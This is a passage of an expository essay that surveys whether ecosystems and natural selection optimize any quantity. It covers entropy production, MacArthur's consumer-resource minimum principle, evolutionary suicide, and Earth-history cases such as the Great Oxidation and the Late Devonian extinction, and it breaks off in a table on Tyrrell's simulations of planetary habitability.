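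A harder problem is where to draw the system's boundary. In the experiments reported in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026), a voltage made silver particles floating in alcohol line up into chains that conducted electricity. When the researchers connected two vials side by side, usually only one formed a good chain, because that chain lowered the voltage available to the other vial. They see this as natural selection in a non-living system. But as the chain improved, most of the heat production shifted from the vial to the circuit powering it. In a model of the process, heat production inside the vial peaks when the total is at half its maximum, then falls while the total keeps rising. Whether the chain maximizes entropy production therefore depends on whether the power supply counts as part of the system.

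The same choice comes up in nature. Chapman and colleagues report that by minimizing drag, which sounds like minimum entropy production, river networks maximize the rate at which the whole river basin uses up the energy of water flowing downhill. For Siders Pond, Vallino and Huber had planned to maximize entropy production over the whole pond. This failed because deep water absorbs all the light with or without life, so countless arrangements gave the same total, and they maximized it separately at each depth instead. *Differences and implications in biogeochemistry from maximizing entropy production locally versus globally* (Vallino, 2011) had already shown that the two methods give different results.

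There was a good physical reason for the change, but a researcher who is free to choose the boundary, period and constraints after seeing the data can make almost any ecosystem fit. Howard Odum's advice on energy policy shows how flexible the constraints can be. In the 1960s he thought the maximum power principle favoured societies that used fossil fuels quickly. Later, as he expected supplies to shrink, he thought it favoured efficient ones.

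The best reply is to fix these choices in advance. Vallino and Huber argue that conventional models usually fail in new conditions because researchers have tuned them to old ones, and that a model based on a true principle should do better. If their model predicted the chemistry of many other ponds without adjustment, that would be strong evidence for their principle. But it would show only that ecosystems follow an optimization principle, as a hanging chain does, not that they have a goal.

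Ecologists are far from having such evidence. Chapman and colleagues found only 11 studies that tested maximum power in ecosystems and 22 ecological studies of maximum entropy production, many of them computer models. They also found no widely accepted derivation of either principle. Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025) are much more confident. In *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution of Life*, they call the principle essential for understanding how life began and evolved. Han and colleagues also support it but acknowledge that it is still heavily debated.

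### Flames and hurricanes

A flame dissipates chemical energy very quickly, and a hurricane does the same with heat from the sea. Vallino and Huber reply that a flame soon goes out, while living things keep dissipating energy by planning around shortages. That is a real difference in how long the dissipation lasts, but nonliving things can also dissipate energy for a long time, as a star does for billions of years.

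Hall and McWhirter think the focus on entropy is a mistake. In their view, evolution favours energy that organisms can use to survive and reproduce, and high entropy production is incidental. This view distinguishes a forest from a fire, but only by appealing to the organisms' interests, which the physical quantity was supposed to replace.

In the Siders Pond model, most of the entropy produced near the surface during the day comes from water and floating particles absorbing sunlight rather than from the chemistry of life. A sterile pond would have produced about a third as much entropy as the three-day version. Algal scum, a pine forest and a black tarpaulin all turn most of the sunlight they receive into heat, and the calculation assigns no value to the birds in the forest.

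## When competition and evolution can be described as optimization

The energy and entropy principles start with a physical quantity and look for ecosystems that maximize it. In 1969 the ecologist Robert MacArthur instead started with equations for species that compete for food, and found that their populations settle where a certain quantity is as small as possible. Marsland, Cui and Mehta (2019), in *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle*, extended this result to many other models and worked out what the quantity means, so we can say exactly what an ecosystem optimizes in these models.

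### Two grazers and two algae

Imagine a pond where small animals graze on algae. Let *N*<sub>i</sub> be the number of grazers of species *i* and *R*<sub>j</sub> the amount of alga *j*. In MacArthur's model they change at the rates

d*N*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *e*<sub>i</sub>*N*<sub>i</sub> (Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>*c*<sub>ij</sub>*R*<sub>j</sub> − *m*<sub>i</sub>)

d*R*<sub>j</sub>/d*t* = (*r*<sub>j</sub>/*K*<sub>j</sub>) *R*<sub>j</sub> (*K*<sub>j</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>) − Σ<sub>i</sub> *N*<sub>i</sub>*c*<sub>ij</sub>*R*<sub>j</sub>

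Here *c*<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which a grazer of species *i* finds and eats alga *j*, *w*<sub>j</sub> is the alga's food value, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is the food each grazer needs for its species' population to hold steady. Grazers turn any surplus into offspring, at a speed that depends on *e*<sub>i</sub>. Without grazers, each alga grows at rate *r*<sub>j</sub> when scarce and levels off at *K*<sub>j</sub>.

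Marsland and colleagues give an example with two consumers (grazers) and two resources (algae). Every *r*, *m* and *w* is 1, and without grazing the algae level off at 4.8 and 2.85. Grazer 1 encounters the two algae at rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and grazer 2 encounters them at rates of 0.4 and 0.6.

Suppose grazer 1 arrives first. It breaks even when 0.5*R*<sub>1</sub> + 0.3*R*<sub>2</sub> = 1, and each alga holds steady when *R*<sub>j</sub> = *K*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *N*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1j</sub>). These equations give a grazer 1 population of 1.55 (in the model's units) and algae levels of 1.08 and 1.53. At those levels, grazer 2 would find 0.4 × 1.08 + 0.6 × 1.53 = 1.35 units of food and needs only 1, so it multiplies if it gets in. The two grazers can both hold steady only when the algae are at 1.67 and 0.56, where both grazers break even.

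| Grazers present | Alga 1 | Alga 2 | Total grazers | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Grazer 1 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.55 | 1.75 |
| Grazer 2 | 1.99 | 0.34 | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| Both | 1.67 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 1.95 |

The last column measures how far the grazers have pushed the algae from their ungrazed levels:

*d* = ½ Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>*r*<sub>j</sub> (*K*<sub>j</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>)² / *K*<sub>j</sub>

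Marsland and colleagues proved that the pond settles in the state with the lowest *d* of all those in which neither grazer could increase. For example, algae at 1 and 0.9 would also stop both grazers from increasing, but *d* would be 2.17 instead of 1.95.

The grazers only eat and breed, so this minimum is a byproduct. A species multiplies and eats the algae down when it finds more food than it needs, and declines when it finds less, so the algae grow back. The algae therefore end up as close to their ungrazed levels as they can get without any grazer species increasing.

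The minimum disturbance rises as new species arrive, because each one rules out some of the states that were possible before. In the table, it goes from 0 to 1.75 and then to 1.95. Marsland and colleagues show that every successful invasion raises the minimum in models of this kind, provided there is only one stable state. This gives the community a direction of change, so if the supply of resources stays the same, an ecologist could in principle tell which of two surveys came later by measuring the algae alone. The pond could not return to an earlier set of species unless something killed the newcomers.

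Other quantities don't change in a consistent direction. The total number of grazers falls slightly when grazer 2 joins grazer 1, but rises when grazer 1 joins grazer 2. Since each grazer eats one unit of food when it breaks even, the flow of food through the grazers changes in the same way. A rule that ecosystems maximize energy flow would therefore be wrong about the first invasion.

### What breaks the symmetry

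The proof requires species to have equal effects on one another. In the pond, one extra unit of grazer 1 reduces the food available to grazer 2 by

4.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 2.85 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 1.47

and one extra unit of grazer 2 reduces the food available to grazer 1 by the same amount. The effects are equal because each grazer depletes the algae in proportion to how much they help it grow. Marsland and colleagues allow abundance to be in any units that make the effects equal, so one large animal may count as several small ones.

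Other models also have a minimum principle if the effects are symmetric, but the formula for *d* is different. MacArthur also studied a version in which predators eat the consumers. Its disturbance includes a term that increases with the number of predators, because the undisturbed environment has no predators.

Many ecosystems lack this symmetry. Microbes often release waste that other species can eat, and those species may give nothing back. Organisms also need several nutrients at once. A plant that is short of nitrogen, for example, still takes up phosphorus, which leaves less for plants that are short of phosphorus.

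Marsland and colleagues can preserve the principle by changing the baseline. They count waste as extra supply and the uptake of nutrients that don't limit growth as reduced supply. The ecosystem then minimizes its disturbance from this adjusted baseline. However, the adjustment depends on the final population sizes, so nobody can calculate it exactly without already knowing the outcome. Their algorithm finds the baseline by successive approximation, and its results agree with direct simulations. The method is therefore useful for calculation, but it is poor evidence that the ecosystem has a target. If the baseline can move with the outcome, the claim comes close to the trick Dovetail warned about, defining the quantity so that whatever happens is optimal.

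Some real organisms seem to meet the original condition. In the 1980s, K. O. Rothhaupt measured how fast two species of rotifer, a kind of microscopic animal, grew on two kinds of algae. Their competition is symmetric only if each rotifer's maximum feeding rate is the same on both algae. One species met this requirement. The other grew more slowly when one alga was very dense, apparently because the crowded cells interfered with its feeding, so Marsland and colleagues left out those measurements. Their model fitted the rest very well. They simulated one rotifer invading the other's culture but did not run the experiment, so the results support the theory's assumptions more than its prediction that disturbance will rise.

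### When natural selection maximizes something

MacArthur's principle starts with a fixed pool of species, but evolution also produces new types. Biologists often assume that the winning types are the best at something. *When Does Evolution Optimise?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008) gives the exact conditions under which this is true.

They define fitness, *ρ*(*X*, *E*), as the long-run growth rate of a rare type *X* in an environment *E*, which includes all the other organisms. They prove that selection maximizes something if and only if there are functions *ψ* and *φ* such that

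sign *ρ*(*X*, *E*) = sign [*ψ*(*X*) + *φ*(*E*)]

*ψ* measures a type's ability to cope, and *φ* measures the quality of the environment. The environment can be very complicated, but the single number *φ* has to capture everything about it that determines whether a type increases or declines.

When this condition holds, selection maximizes *ψ*. Suppose that *X* is the only type present and its population has stopped growing, so that *φ*(*E*) = −*ψ*(*X*). A new type *Y* can then increase only if *ψ*(*Y*) is greater than *ψ*(*X*). If *Y* takes over, the quality of the environment falls to −*ψ*(*Y*), so every gain in the ability to cope brings an equal loss in environmental quality. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimization principle, because selection leaves the worst environment that the winning type can endure.

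The simplest example is competition for one resource. Suppose that phosphorus alone limits the algae in a lake, and that three types need at least 5, 3 and 2 micrograms per litre to maintain their populations. The first type multiplies until it reduces the phosphorus to 5. The second can still grow at that level, so it multiplies and brings the phosphorus down to 3, which starves the first. The third then brings it down to 2. Selection therefore favours the type that needs the least phosphorus, which is also the type that leaves the least in the water. Here *φ* is the phosphorus concentration and *ψ* is minus the minimum concentration a type needs.

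Metz and colleagues also describe birds that compete for nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, each with one breeding bird, and half of all birds survive the winter. If each breeder raises 3 young, there are 400 birds in autumn and 200 in spring, so 100 birds fail to find a site. If the birds then evolve to gather more food and raise 7 young each, there are 800 birds in autumn and 400 in spring, and 300 fail to find a site. Evolution has more than doubled the number of young per nest, but there are still only 100 breeders, and a bird's chance of getting a nest site has halved.

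If crowding is the only thing that limits a population, the type that tolerates the most crowding wins, and selection maximizes population size. Population size sounds like a more attractive quantity to maximize, but this is also a case of pessimization, since the largest population has the worst crowding.

### Coexistence and rankings

If selection maximizes *ψ*, then *ψ* ranks types from worst to best. No two types can then each invade the other, and there can be no cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No such *ψ* exists for the two grazers in MacArthur's pond, because each can invade a pond that the other occupies. Their environment has two dimensions, the amounts of the two algae, and neither grazer is better at every combination of those amounts.

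The pond still minimizes *d*, so MacArthur's principle differs from the one that Metz and colleagues studied. The minimum describes the environment that all the grazers together leave behind, not a score that selection could raise in each species.

Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, explain that in models like MacArthur's, the number of consumer species that can stably coexist generally cannot exceed the number of resources. With a single resource, usually only one species survives. So in the simplest case where selection optimizes, competition also eliminates diversity. In a lake where many species coexist, no single ranking determines the outcome.

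Metz and colleagues conclude that such principles are rather special. They suspect that optimization is common in published models because of "our own, unwitting or deliberate, moulding of evolutionary scenarios". But Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (*When Do Optimisation Arguments Make Evolutionary Sense?*, 2011) acknowledge that optimization arguments seem to work rather well in practice despite their flawed method.

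These two observations are compatible. At an evolutionary endpoint, each surviving type has the highest possible fitness *in the environment the survivors have created*. A biologist who takes that environment as given can therefore often predict how an animal should forage or when it should breed. But evolution has not necessarily improved the environment or made the animals more numerous or better fed than their ancestors.

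### Selection that ends in extinction

The worst environment that a type can endure may be one that cannot last. In self-extinction by selection, also called evolutionary suicide, natural selection drives a viable population to extinction. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, studied a resource and the consumers that harvest it. With a single type of harvester, the resource *N* and the harvesters *C* change at the rates

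d*N*/d*t* = *N* (18*N*/(1 + *N*) − 1 − 8*N*) − *sNC*

d*C*/d*t* = 0.9*sNC* − (0.1 + *μC*) *C*

Here *s* is the intensity of harvesting, and *μ* measures how much harvesters harm one another directly. The resource reproduces poorly when scarce, as animals may when they have trouble finding mates. Without harvesters, it settles at 1 if it starts above 0.125 and dies out if it starts below.

A rare mutant with intensity *s*′ grows at the rate

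0.9*s*′*N* − 0.1 − *μC*

where *N* and *C* are the average levels that the existing population maintains. This rate always increases with *s*′, so a mutant that harvests harder can always spread. With *μ* set at 6, the equations give these steady levels:

| Harvesting intensity | Resource | Harvesters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4.28 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
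| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At first, harder harvesting supports more harvesters. Past an intensity of about 3, their number falls, but selection still favours harder harvesting because each mutant gets more than its neighbours. Just above 4.28, the steady state disappears and both populations die out. This is a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which each person sharing a pasture gains by grazing more animals, and together they ruin it.

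In this case selection does not optimize anything, because a mutant's success depends on two features of the environment, the resource and the number of harvesters. Parvinen and Dieckmann set *μ* to zero and showed that optimizing selection can cause self-extinction, contrary to biologists' impression. A mutant's success then depends only on the average amount of resource, so selection favours whichever harvester can survive on the least.

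When *μ* is zero and the intensity is 0.15, the populations settle to steady levels. By 0.2234, they rise and fall in a regular cycle, and by 0.2240 both die out. They die out because the swings become so large that the resource falls too low to recover, even though its steady level would still be about 0.5, four times the level below which it dies out on its own. Parvinen and Dieckmann explain that the most efficient consumer can be too efficient to survive.

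They found the same thing in an even simpler model, where the only trait that evolves is a population's growth rate *s*. Next year's population is *sN*²e<sup>−*N*</sup>, where *N* is this year's. A type with a higher *s* always has the same proportional advantage, so selection continually raises *s*, and the population begins to fluctuate chaotically. When *s* reaches about 19.63, the population can peak at 10.6 and crash the next year to 0.054, the level below which it shrinks to nothing. Any further increase in *s* drives it extinct.

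Self-extinction needs a threshold like the one in the harvesting model, and cannot happen in models where the population would dwindle smoothly to zero. Parvinen and Dieckmann list other things that can prevent it: harvesting harder may have drawbacks for the harvester, some organisms may escape to new places, or neighbours may be relatives, which favours restraint. They still suggest that self-extinction may be fairly common, because the fossil record contains a huge number of extinctions whose causes are hard to determine.

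### Cheating bacteria

Experiments provide evidence of self-extinction in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that cooperates when it starves. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes how tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. Only a small minority become spores, and the others die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

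In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported an experiment in which they put mixtures of normal and cheating microbial strains through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. Cheaters can spread at the whole population's expense. Some of the mixed populations crashed and some died out, while in others the cheaters persisted without doing much damage.

This is good evidence that selection within a population can destroy the population, because the cheaters had a measurable advantage over the cells they depended on. But the researchers chose the strains and starved them repeatedly in the laboratory. In soil, groups without cheaters might survive and recolonize places where others had died out. Evolution can also counteract cheating. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes experiments in which continual exploitation by cheaters led to the evolution of a cooperative strain that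 suppresses them, probably by producing an inhibitory substance.

Bacterial strains that cooperate well among themselves can also harm one another. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, starved nine natural strains in every possible pair. In most pairs, each strain harmed the other and the total number of spores fell, sometimes to zero. How a strain responded to mixing mattered more for winning than how many spores it made alone. Selection in these mixtures would therefore not reliably favour the most productive strain.

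### How often evolution optimizes a population

People who expect evolution to benefit a population usually have some particular property in mind, such as its size. Rohr and Loeuille (2022), in *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties*, examined three of these: how fast a population grows when it is small, how large it becomes, and how quickly it recovers from a small disturbance. In their basic model, a population of type *x* changes at the rate

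d*N*/d*t* = *N* (*r*(*x*) − *αN*)

where *r* is the growth rate when there is no crowding and *α* is the strength of competition. The population settles at *r*/*α*, and the speed of recovery equals *r*. What evolution maximizes depends on what the evolving trait affects.

| The trait affects | Growth rate | Population size | Speed of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the type's own growth rate | Maximized | Maximized | Maximized |
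| Its growth rate and its sensitivity to crowding | Not in general | Maximized | Not in general |
| How strongly it competes with each other type | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |

In the middle case, a larger population can be much less resilient. In one of Rohr and Loeuille's examples, *r* is proportional to e<sup>−*x*</sup> and *α* to e<sup>−1.1*x*</sup>. Selection continually raises *x*, because the population size, *r*/*α*, is proportional to e<sup>0.1*x*</sup>. When *x* has risen from 0 to 2, the population is 22% larger but recovers 86% more slowly.

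In the last case, types can compete less by using different resources, which lets one population split into two types that coexist. In Rohr and Loeuille's simulation, evolution increased both the total population and the speed of recovery as the two types diverged, but it didn't maximize either.

Rohr and Loeuille think that most ecologically important traits fall into this last group. Body size, for example, affects what an animal eats, what eats it and which rivals it can beat, so they see no reason to expect its evolution to optimize any of the three properties. Their model follows one evolving population, but an ecosystem contains many, and each changes the conditions for the others.

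The results matter for fisheries, where heavy fishing has favoured fish that mature earlier and at a smaller size. Rohr and Loeuille note that this change in Newfoundland cod may be one reason the population has not recovered.

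## What Earth's history shows about life's effect on its own conditions

Models of self-extinction concern one or two species at a time. In 2009 the palaeontologist Peter Ward argued that life as a whole tends to damage itself in much the same way, by making the Earth less fit for life. He called this the Medea hypothesis, after the woman in Greek myth who killed her own children, and intended it as a direct challenge to Gaia. He argued that microbes have caused mass extinctions that pushed the planet back toward the microbial state it has been in for most of its history. He left out the extinction of the dinosaurs, because an asteroid at least partly caused it, but counted human-caused climate change as the latest example.

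A single disaster caused by life would show that life does not always stabilize its surroundings. Establishing the Medea hypothesis would take evidence that life's tendency toward harm outweighs whatever it does to keep the planet habitable. Even if Ward is wrong about the harm, life may not be the reason Earth has stayed habitable for more than three billion years. Chemical reactions between air and rock could also explain it, as could luck.

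### Oxygen and ice

Before life, the air near the ground contained only about one part of oxygen in a trillion. Cyanobacteria changed that, because their photosynthesis splits water and releases oxygen as waste. Kasting and Ji (2025), in *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, think cyanobacteria were producing a lot of oxygen by about 2.7 billion years ago. At first the oxygen stayed near the patches of sea where cyanobacteria were growing, because it reacted with other gases within hours as the wind carried it away.

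Geologists use sulfur to date the rise of oxygen in the whole atmosphere. When ultraviolet light breaks up volcanic sulfur dioxide in air without oxygen, the products contain an unusual mixture of sulfur isotopes (sulfur atoms with different masses), which ends up in sediments. Once oxygen passed about a hundred-thousandth of its present level, it would have turned nearly all the sulfur into sulfate and erased this mixture. The mixture almost disappears from rocks younger than about 2.3 billion years. *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth's Great Oxidation Episode* (2026) dates the start of this rise, called the Great Oxidation, to about 2.43 billion years ago.

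Supporters of the Medea hypothesis blame the new oxygen for two disasters, a mass poisoning and a severe ice age. Lovelock and Margulis had already described the poisoning as a crisis that life's regulation of its environment survived. The supposed mass extinction from this poisoning is inferred from the chemistry of oxygen. There are no fossils to show which microbes lived before and after, so nobody knows how many kinds disappeared.

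The explanation for the freeze involves methane, a strong greenhouse gas. Without oxygen, a methane molecule would have lasted 1,000 to 10,000 years, compared with about 10 today. Microbes making methane at today's rate could therefore have built up about 1,000 parts per million, more than 500 times the present level. Kasting's group estimates the level was between 100 and 1,000 parts per million, enough to warm the planet by 6 to 12 °C while the Sun was dimmer. Oxygen would then have removed much of this warming.

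Ice may have covered nearly the whole planet (a "Snowball Earth") in two periods, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago and 800 to 600 million years ago, and oxygen was rising in both. This timing is Kasting and Ji's main evidence. They ask why the glaciations would coincide with rising oxygen if falling carbon dioxide caused them, and conclude that life's influence on the climate may have been "generally destabilizing".

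The burial of dead algae may answer their question. When mud buries algae before they decay, the carbon they took up stays out of the air and the oxygen they released stays in it. Burial can therefore raise oxygen and cool the planet at the same time, without any change in methane. Kasting and Ji expect carbon dioxide to change slowly and gently, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Life would be partly responsible for the cooling whether burial or a change in methane caused it.

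The methane explanation also requires that the atmosphere held plenty of methane before oxygen rose. In one model that Kasting and Ji discuss, methane had already fallen to 1 part per million by the time oxygen rose. In another, it never exceeded that level. They reply that hydrogen, which many methane-making microbes live on, could have remained common wherever oxygen had not spread. They also point out that one of these models leaves those microbes out. Settling the matter would take a detailed three-dimensional model.

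The order of events is uncertain too, partly because there were several glaciations. Three layers of glacial debris in Ontario record the Huronian glaciations. The Makganyene glaciation left debris in South Africa when that land was near the equator, which makes it a better candidate for a Snowball Earth. In 2005 Robert Kopp and colleagues placed the Makganyene after all three Huronian glaciations and attributed only the Makganyene to oxygen, because they held that cyanobacteria had not yet evolved during the Huronian ones. Geologists have since dated volcanic rocks associated with the Makganyene debris to about 2.43 billion years ago. That date would make the Makganyene glaciation older than at least the last Huronian glaciation, and about as old as the start of the Great Oxidation.

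*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) cites recent evidence that oxygen began to rise before the glaciations, as the methane explanation requires. But oxygen apparently peaked between glaciations, according to *A nutrient control*. That could mean that a rise in oxygen caused the next freeze, or that a thaw caused the next rise in oxygen. *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* (2025), which counts three or possibly four global glaciations, says the causal relationship is still obscure. It is fairly likely that cyanobacteria helped freeze the planet, but much less certain that they did so by destroying methane.

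### A collapse without fossils

Atmospheric oxygen seems to have risen to a level that could not be sustained during the Great Oxidation Event. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) gives estimates of peak oxygen from 1% to 40% of the present level and dates its collapse to before 2.06 billion years ago. Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues argued in *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation* (2019) that the biosphere shrank at the same time, by more than at any other point in the geological record. Their evidence comes from barite, a sulfate mineral, which they collected on the Belcher Islands in Hudson Bay.

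Their method depends on oxygen's three stable isotopes, which have masses of 16, 17 and 18. Most processes sort these isotopes by mass, so that any change in oxygen-17 is about half the change in oxygen-18. Reactions driven by ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere break this rule. They exchange isotopes between oxygen and carbon dioxide and leave the oxygen with too little oxygen-17. Photosynthesis reduces the shortage by adding new oxygen from water, which has the normal mixture. As a rough approximation,

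shortage of oxygen-17 ∝ carbon dioxide / photosynthesis

so if the shortage doubles while carbon dioxide stays the same, photosynthesis has halved. When oxygen from the air weathers sulfide minerals on land, some of it becomes part of the sulfate that rivers carry to the sea. Barite can then preserve that sulfate for billions of years.

To estimate photosynthesis from the isotopes, researchers have to assume how much carbon dioxide and oxygen the air contained. In *Triple oxygen isotope evidence for limited mid-Proterozoic primary productivity*, Crockford, Hayles and colleagues had used the method on rocks from the long period after the collapse. They estimated that photosynthesis was between 6% and 41% of its pre-industrial level, with lower estimates if the air contained less oxygen. If photosynthesis had reached today's level at the height of the boom, it would have fallen by between 59%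 and 94% to reach that range. Nobody has measured the peak, so this is only an illustration, and a smaller boom would mean a smaller fall. Kasting and Ji think oxygen later settled at about a tenth of its present level, which would favour the higher estimates and so a less severe collapse.

Barite is used to estimate how much photosynthesis was going on, not how many species there were. A lake can lose most of its algae when its nutrients run out without losing a single species. It is therefore misleading when Stanford's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* compares the event with the loss of nearly three-quarters of all plant and animal species 65 million years ago, and when *Uncovering a decline in Earth's adolescent biosphere* suggests that it may have been more severe than the great extinctions of later times. Researchers infer this "mass extinction" without fossils,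 as they do the one attributed to oxygen poisoning microbes, and this event may not have been an extinction at all.

How oxygen from the air gets into the sulfate is also uncertain. Bao, Peng and Cao (2024), in *Origin of sulfate in post-snowball-Earth oceans*, examined barite from about 635 million years ago and concluded that rivers were probably not the main source of its unusual oxygen. The oxygen may instead have entered when hydrogen sulfide reacted with oxygen in shallow seas, though they say this explanation needs much more testing. If something similar happened in the much older Belcher Islands barite, the estimate of photosynthesis might need revising. The size of the earlier boom is uncertain as well. Carbon isotopes from the period once seemed to imply a great deal of oxygen, but *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* (2025) reports agreement that they need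 not imply levels far above today's.

The leading explanation for the collapse is a shortage of nutrients. According to Stanford's account, photosynthesis and the weathering of rocks filled the air with oxygen until microbes exhausted the ocean's nutrients. Dodd, Li and colleagues (2025) support a link with nutrients. They estimated phosphorus in ancient seawater from the phosphate trapped in carbonate rocks, and found that it rose and fell with carbon isotopes that reflect how much organisms were growing.

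On this account, the organisms brought the collapse on themselves, as Ward's hypothesis predicts. But a boom that ends when the food runs out does not necessarily leave life worse off than before it. Crockford and colleagues compared their estimates with others from earlier and later times and found that photosynthesis increased over the long run along with oxygen, so the biosphere was probably more productive after the collapse than before the Great Oxidation.

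### Land plants and suffocating seas

The Late Devonian extinction, about 372 million years ago, did leave fossils. It eliminated roughly 80% of marine animal life in two main pulses, with severe losses among the animals that built tropical reefs. Some researchers hold the spread of land plants responsible:

1. Plants break up rock as they grow, which releases phosphorus.
2. Rivers carry the phosphorus to the sea, where algae multiply.
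3. The algae die, and the microbes that decompose them use up the oxygen in the water.
4. Mud buries some of the dead algae, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet.

The first three steps are much the same as when fertilizer washes into a lake. The timing is plausible, since vascular plants, which have internal tubes for carrying water, were widespread by about 370 million years ago, according to *Evolution of phosphate scouting in the terrestrial biosphere* (2024).

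In *Recurring marine phosphorus spikes during major palaeozoic mass extinctions and climate change*, Dodd, Li and colleagues (2026) produced the first direct record of phosphorus in the sea during the extinction, using carbonate rocks from Western Australia, South China and Nevada. In all three places, phosphorus began to rise before the first pulse of extinction and peaked around the start of the second. Phosphorus in the rock increased by about 20% in Australia, two-thirds in China and 80% in Nevada. Uranium isotopes, which indicate how much of the sea floor lacked oxygen, suggest that oxygen-poor water was spreading at the same time.

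This is good evidence that nutrients contributed to the extinction, because local accidents would be unlikely to produce the same pattern on three distant coasts. But phosphorus is not the whole explanation. It peaked again after the second pulse, and oxygen-poor water seems to have spread again, yet there was no new extinction. Dodd and colleagues suggest that the later peak delayed the recovery. They also found that phosphorus was still low during the first pulse of an earlier mass extinction, about 445 million years ago.

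Part of this process is the opposite of homeostasis. Sediments tend to trap phosphorus when the water above them contains oxygen, and to release it when the oxygen is gone. So a loss of oxygen adds phosphorus to the water, which feeds more algae, and their decay uses up more oxygen. A slower process works in the other direction. In Dodd and colleagues' computer model, burying all that carbon raised oxygen in the air, which should eventually help the sea to recover. Tropical seas cooled by more than 5 °C during the extinction, but the model cooled by about that much only in runs where the carbon isotopes changed several times more than they do in the rocks. Dodd and colleagues suspect that the model's climate responds too weakly to carbon dioxide.

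Plants may well have helped to deplete the Devonian seas of oxygen, but the evidence is circumstantial. The weakest part is the source of the phosphorus. Large volcanic eruptions could also have supplied it, since fresh lava weathers quickly, and Dodd and colleagues do not settle which was responsible. *Massive wildfires followed oceanic anoxic events during the Late Devonian* (2026) gives evidence against another possibility, that burning forests released the nutrients. The fires increased only after the seas had lost oxygen, so they were more likely a result of the crisis than its cause.

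### Whether anything could count against Gaia

Defenders of Gaia can accept most of this history, because in sequential selection a biosphere finds its stable states through upheavals. Arthur and Nicholson cite the Great Oxidation as an example of dramatic change because it let organisms use oxygen to get energy from food. According to *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event* (2025), the oxygen that entered the sea prepared the way for complex multicellular life. Oxygen also produced the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light.

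Even the quiet period that followed fits this reply. From 1.8 to 0.8 billion years ago, the climate and carbon isotopes changed so little that geologists call the period the "boring billion". Kasting and Ji think a feedback held oxygen at about a tenth of its present level. If oxygen had fallen, less of it would have reacted with old organic matter in exposed rocks, so it would have built up again. Other estimates of oxygen are as low as a ten-thousandth of the present level, so a steady 10% is not settled.

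In this form, the reply protects the Gaia hypothesis by making it compatible with almost any evidence. If calm periods are evidence of regulation and disasters are part of the search for it, only the death of all life would count against the hypothesis, and observer selection means that nobody could be there to see it.

Entropic Gaia is a better version because it predicts that upheavals caused by life should become rarer. The geological record does not clearly support this. The calmest billion years came in the middle of Earth's history, followed by more Snowball glaciations and then the extinctions of 445 and 372 million years ago. If life caused most of these, they count against the prediction. A defender could fairly reply that there are too few events to establish a trend, and that geologists have probably missed many early ones because old rocks are scarce and microbes leave few fossils.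 But these problems weaken the evidence for the prediction as well as the evidence against it.

The rise of oxygen made animals possible, which shows only that a disaster can benefit those who come later. Animals appeared well over a billion years after the Great Oxidation, so their future existence cannot explain why oxygen rose. Because we breathe oxygen, it is also hard for us to judge fairly whether the change was an improvement. Most of the microbes alive before the change might have been better off without it.

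Ward's Medea hypothesis has a similar weakness, since life has survived every crisis it may have caused. If that survival does not count against a tendency to self-destruction, Ward needs to explain what would. The long-term rise in photosynthesis is evidence against the strong version of his hypothesis, and the three episodes are evidence against any version of Gaia in which life reliably protects the conditions it needs.

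### One hundred thousand random planets

Whether or not life caused these crises, the Earth has had liquid water for three or four billion years, even though the Sun has brightened. The climate also depends on a small stock of carbon in the air, sea, soil and living things, which geological processes replace in only about 100,000 years. If the supply and removal of carbon had stayed 25% out of balance, the oceans could have frozen within a few million years or boiled away within a few tens of millions. Many scientists infer that some strong feedback must have operated throughout. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, asked how much of this stability could have been luck.

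Tyrrell's model has a single variable, the surface temperature *T*, which changes at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = *f*(*T*) + *φt*

Here *f*(*T*) combines all the feedbacks on a planet, and *φ* is a slow trend such as the brightening of a star. Tyrrell created each planet by assigning random rates of warming or cooling to between 2 and 20 evenly spaced temperatures from −10 to 60 °C. The planet tends to return to a temperature if *f* is positive below it and negative above it. If the signs are reversed, any departure from that temperature grows.

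Each planet started at a random temperature and suffered random shocks, which represented events such as asteroid impacts and huge eruptions. Over three billion years, a planet received on average 12,000 small shocks of about 2 °C, 220 of about 8 °C, and two or three of about 32 °C. A run failed if the temperature left the range from −10 to 60 °C. In preliminary tests with fairly mild shocks, a planet with no feedbacks failed in all 1,000 runs, and one with ideal feedbacks succeeded in all 1,000.

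Tyrrell then simulated 100,000 random planets 100 times each. About 1.45% of the runs succeeded. The table compares the results with what we would expect at that success rate if only luck mattered or if only the planet's feedbacks did.

| | Luck alone | Feedbacks alone | Simulation |
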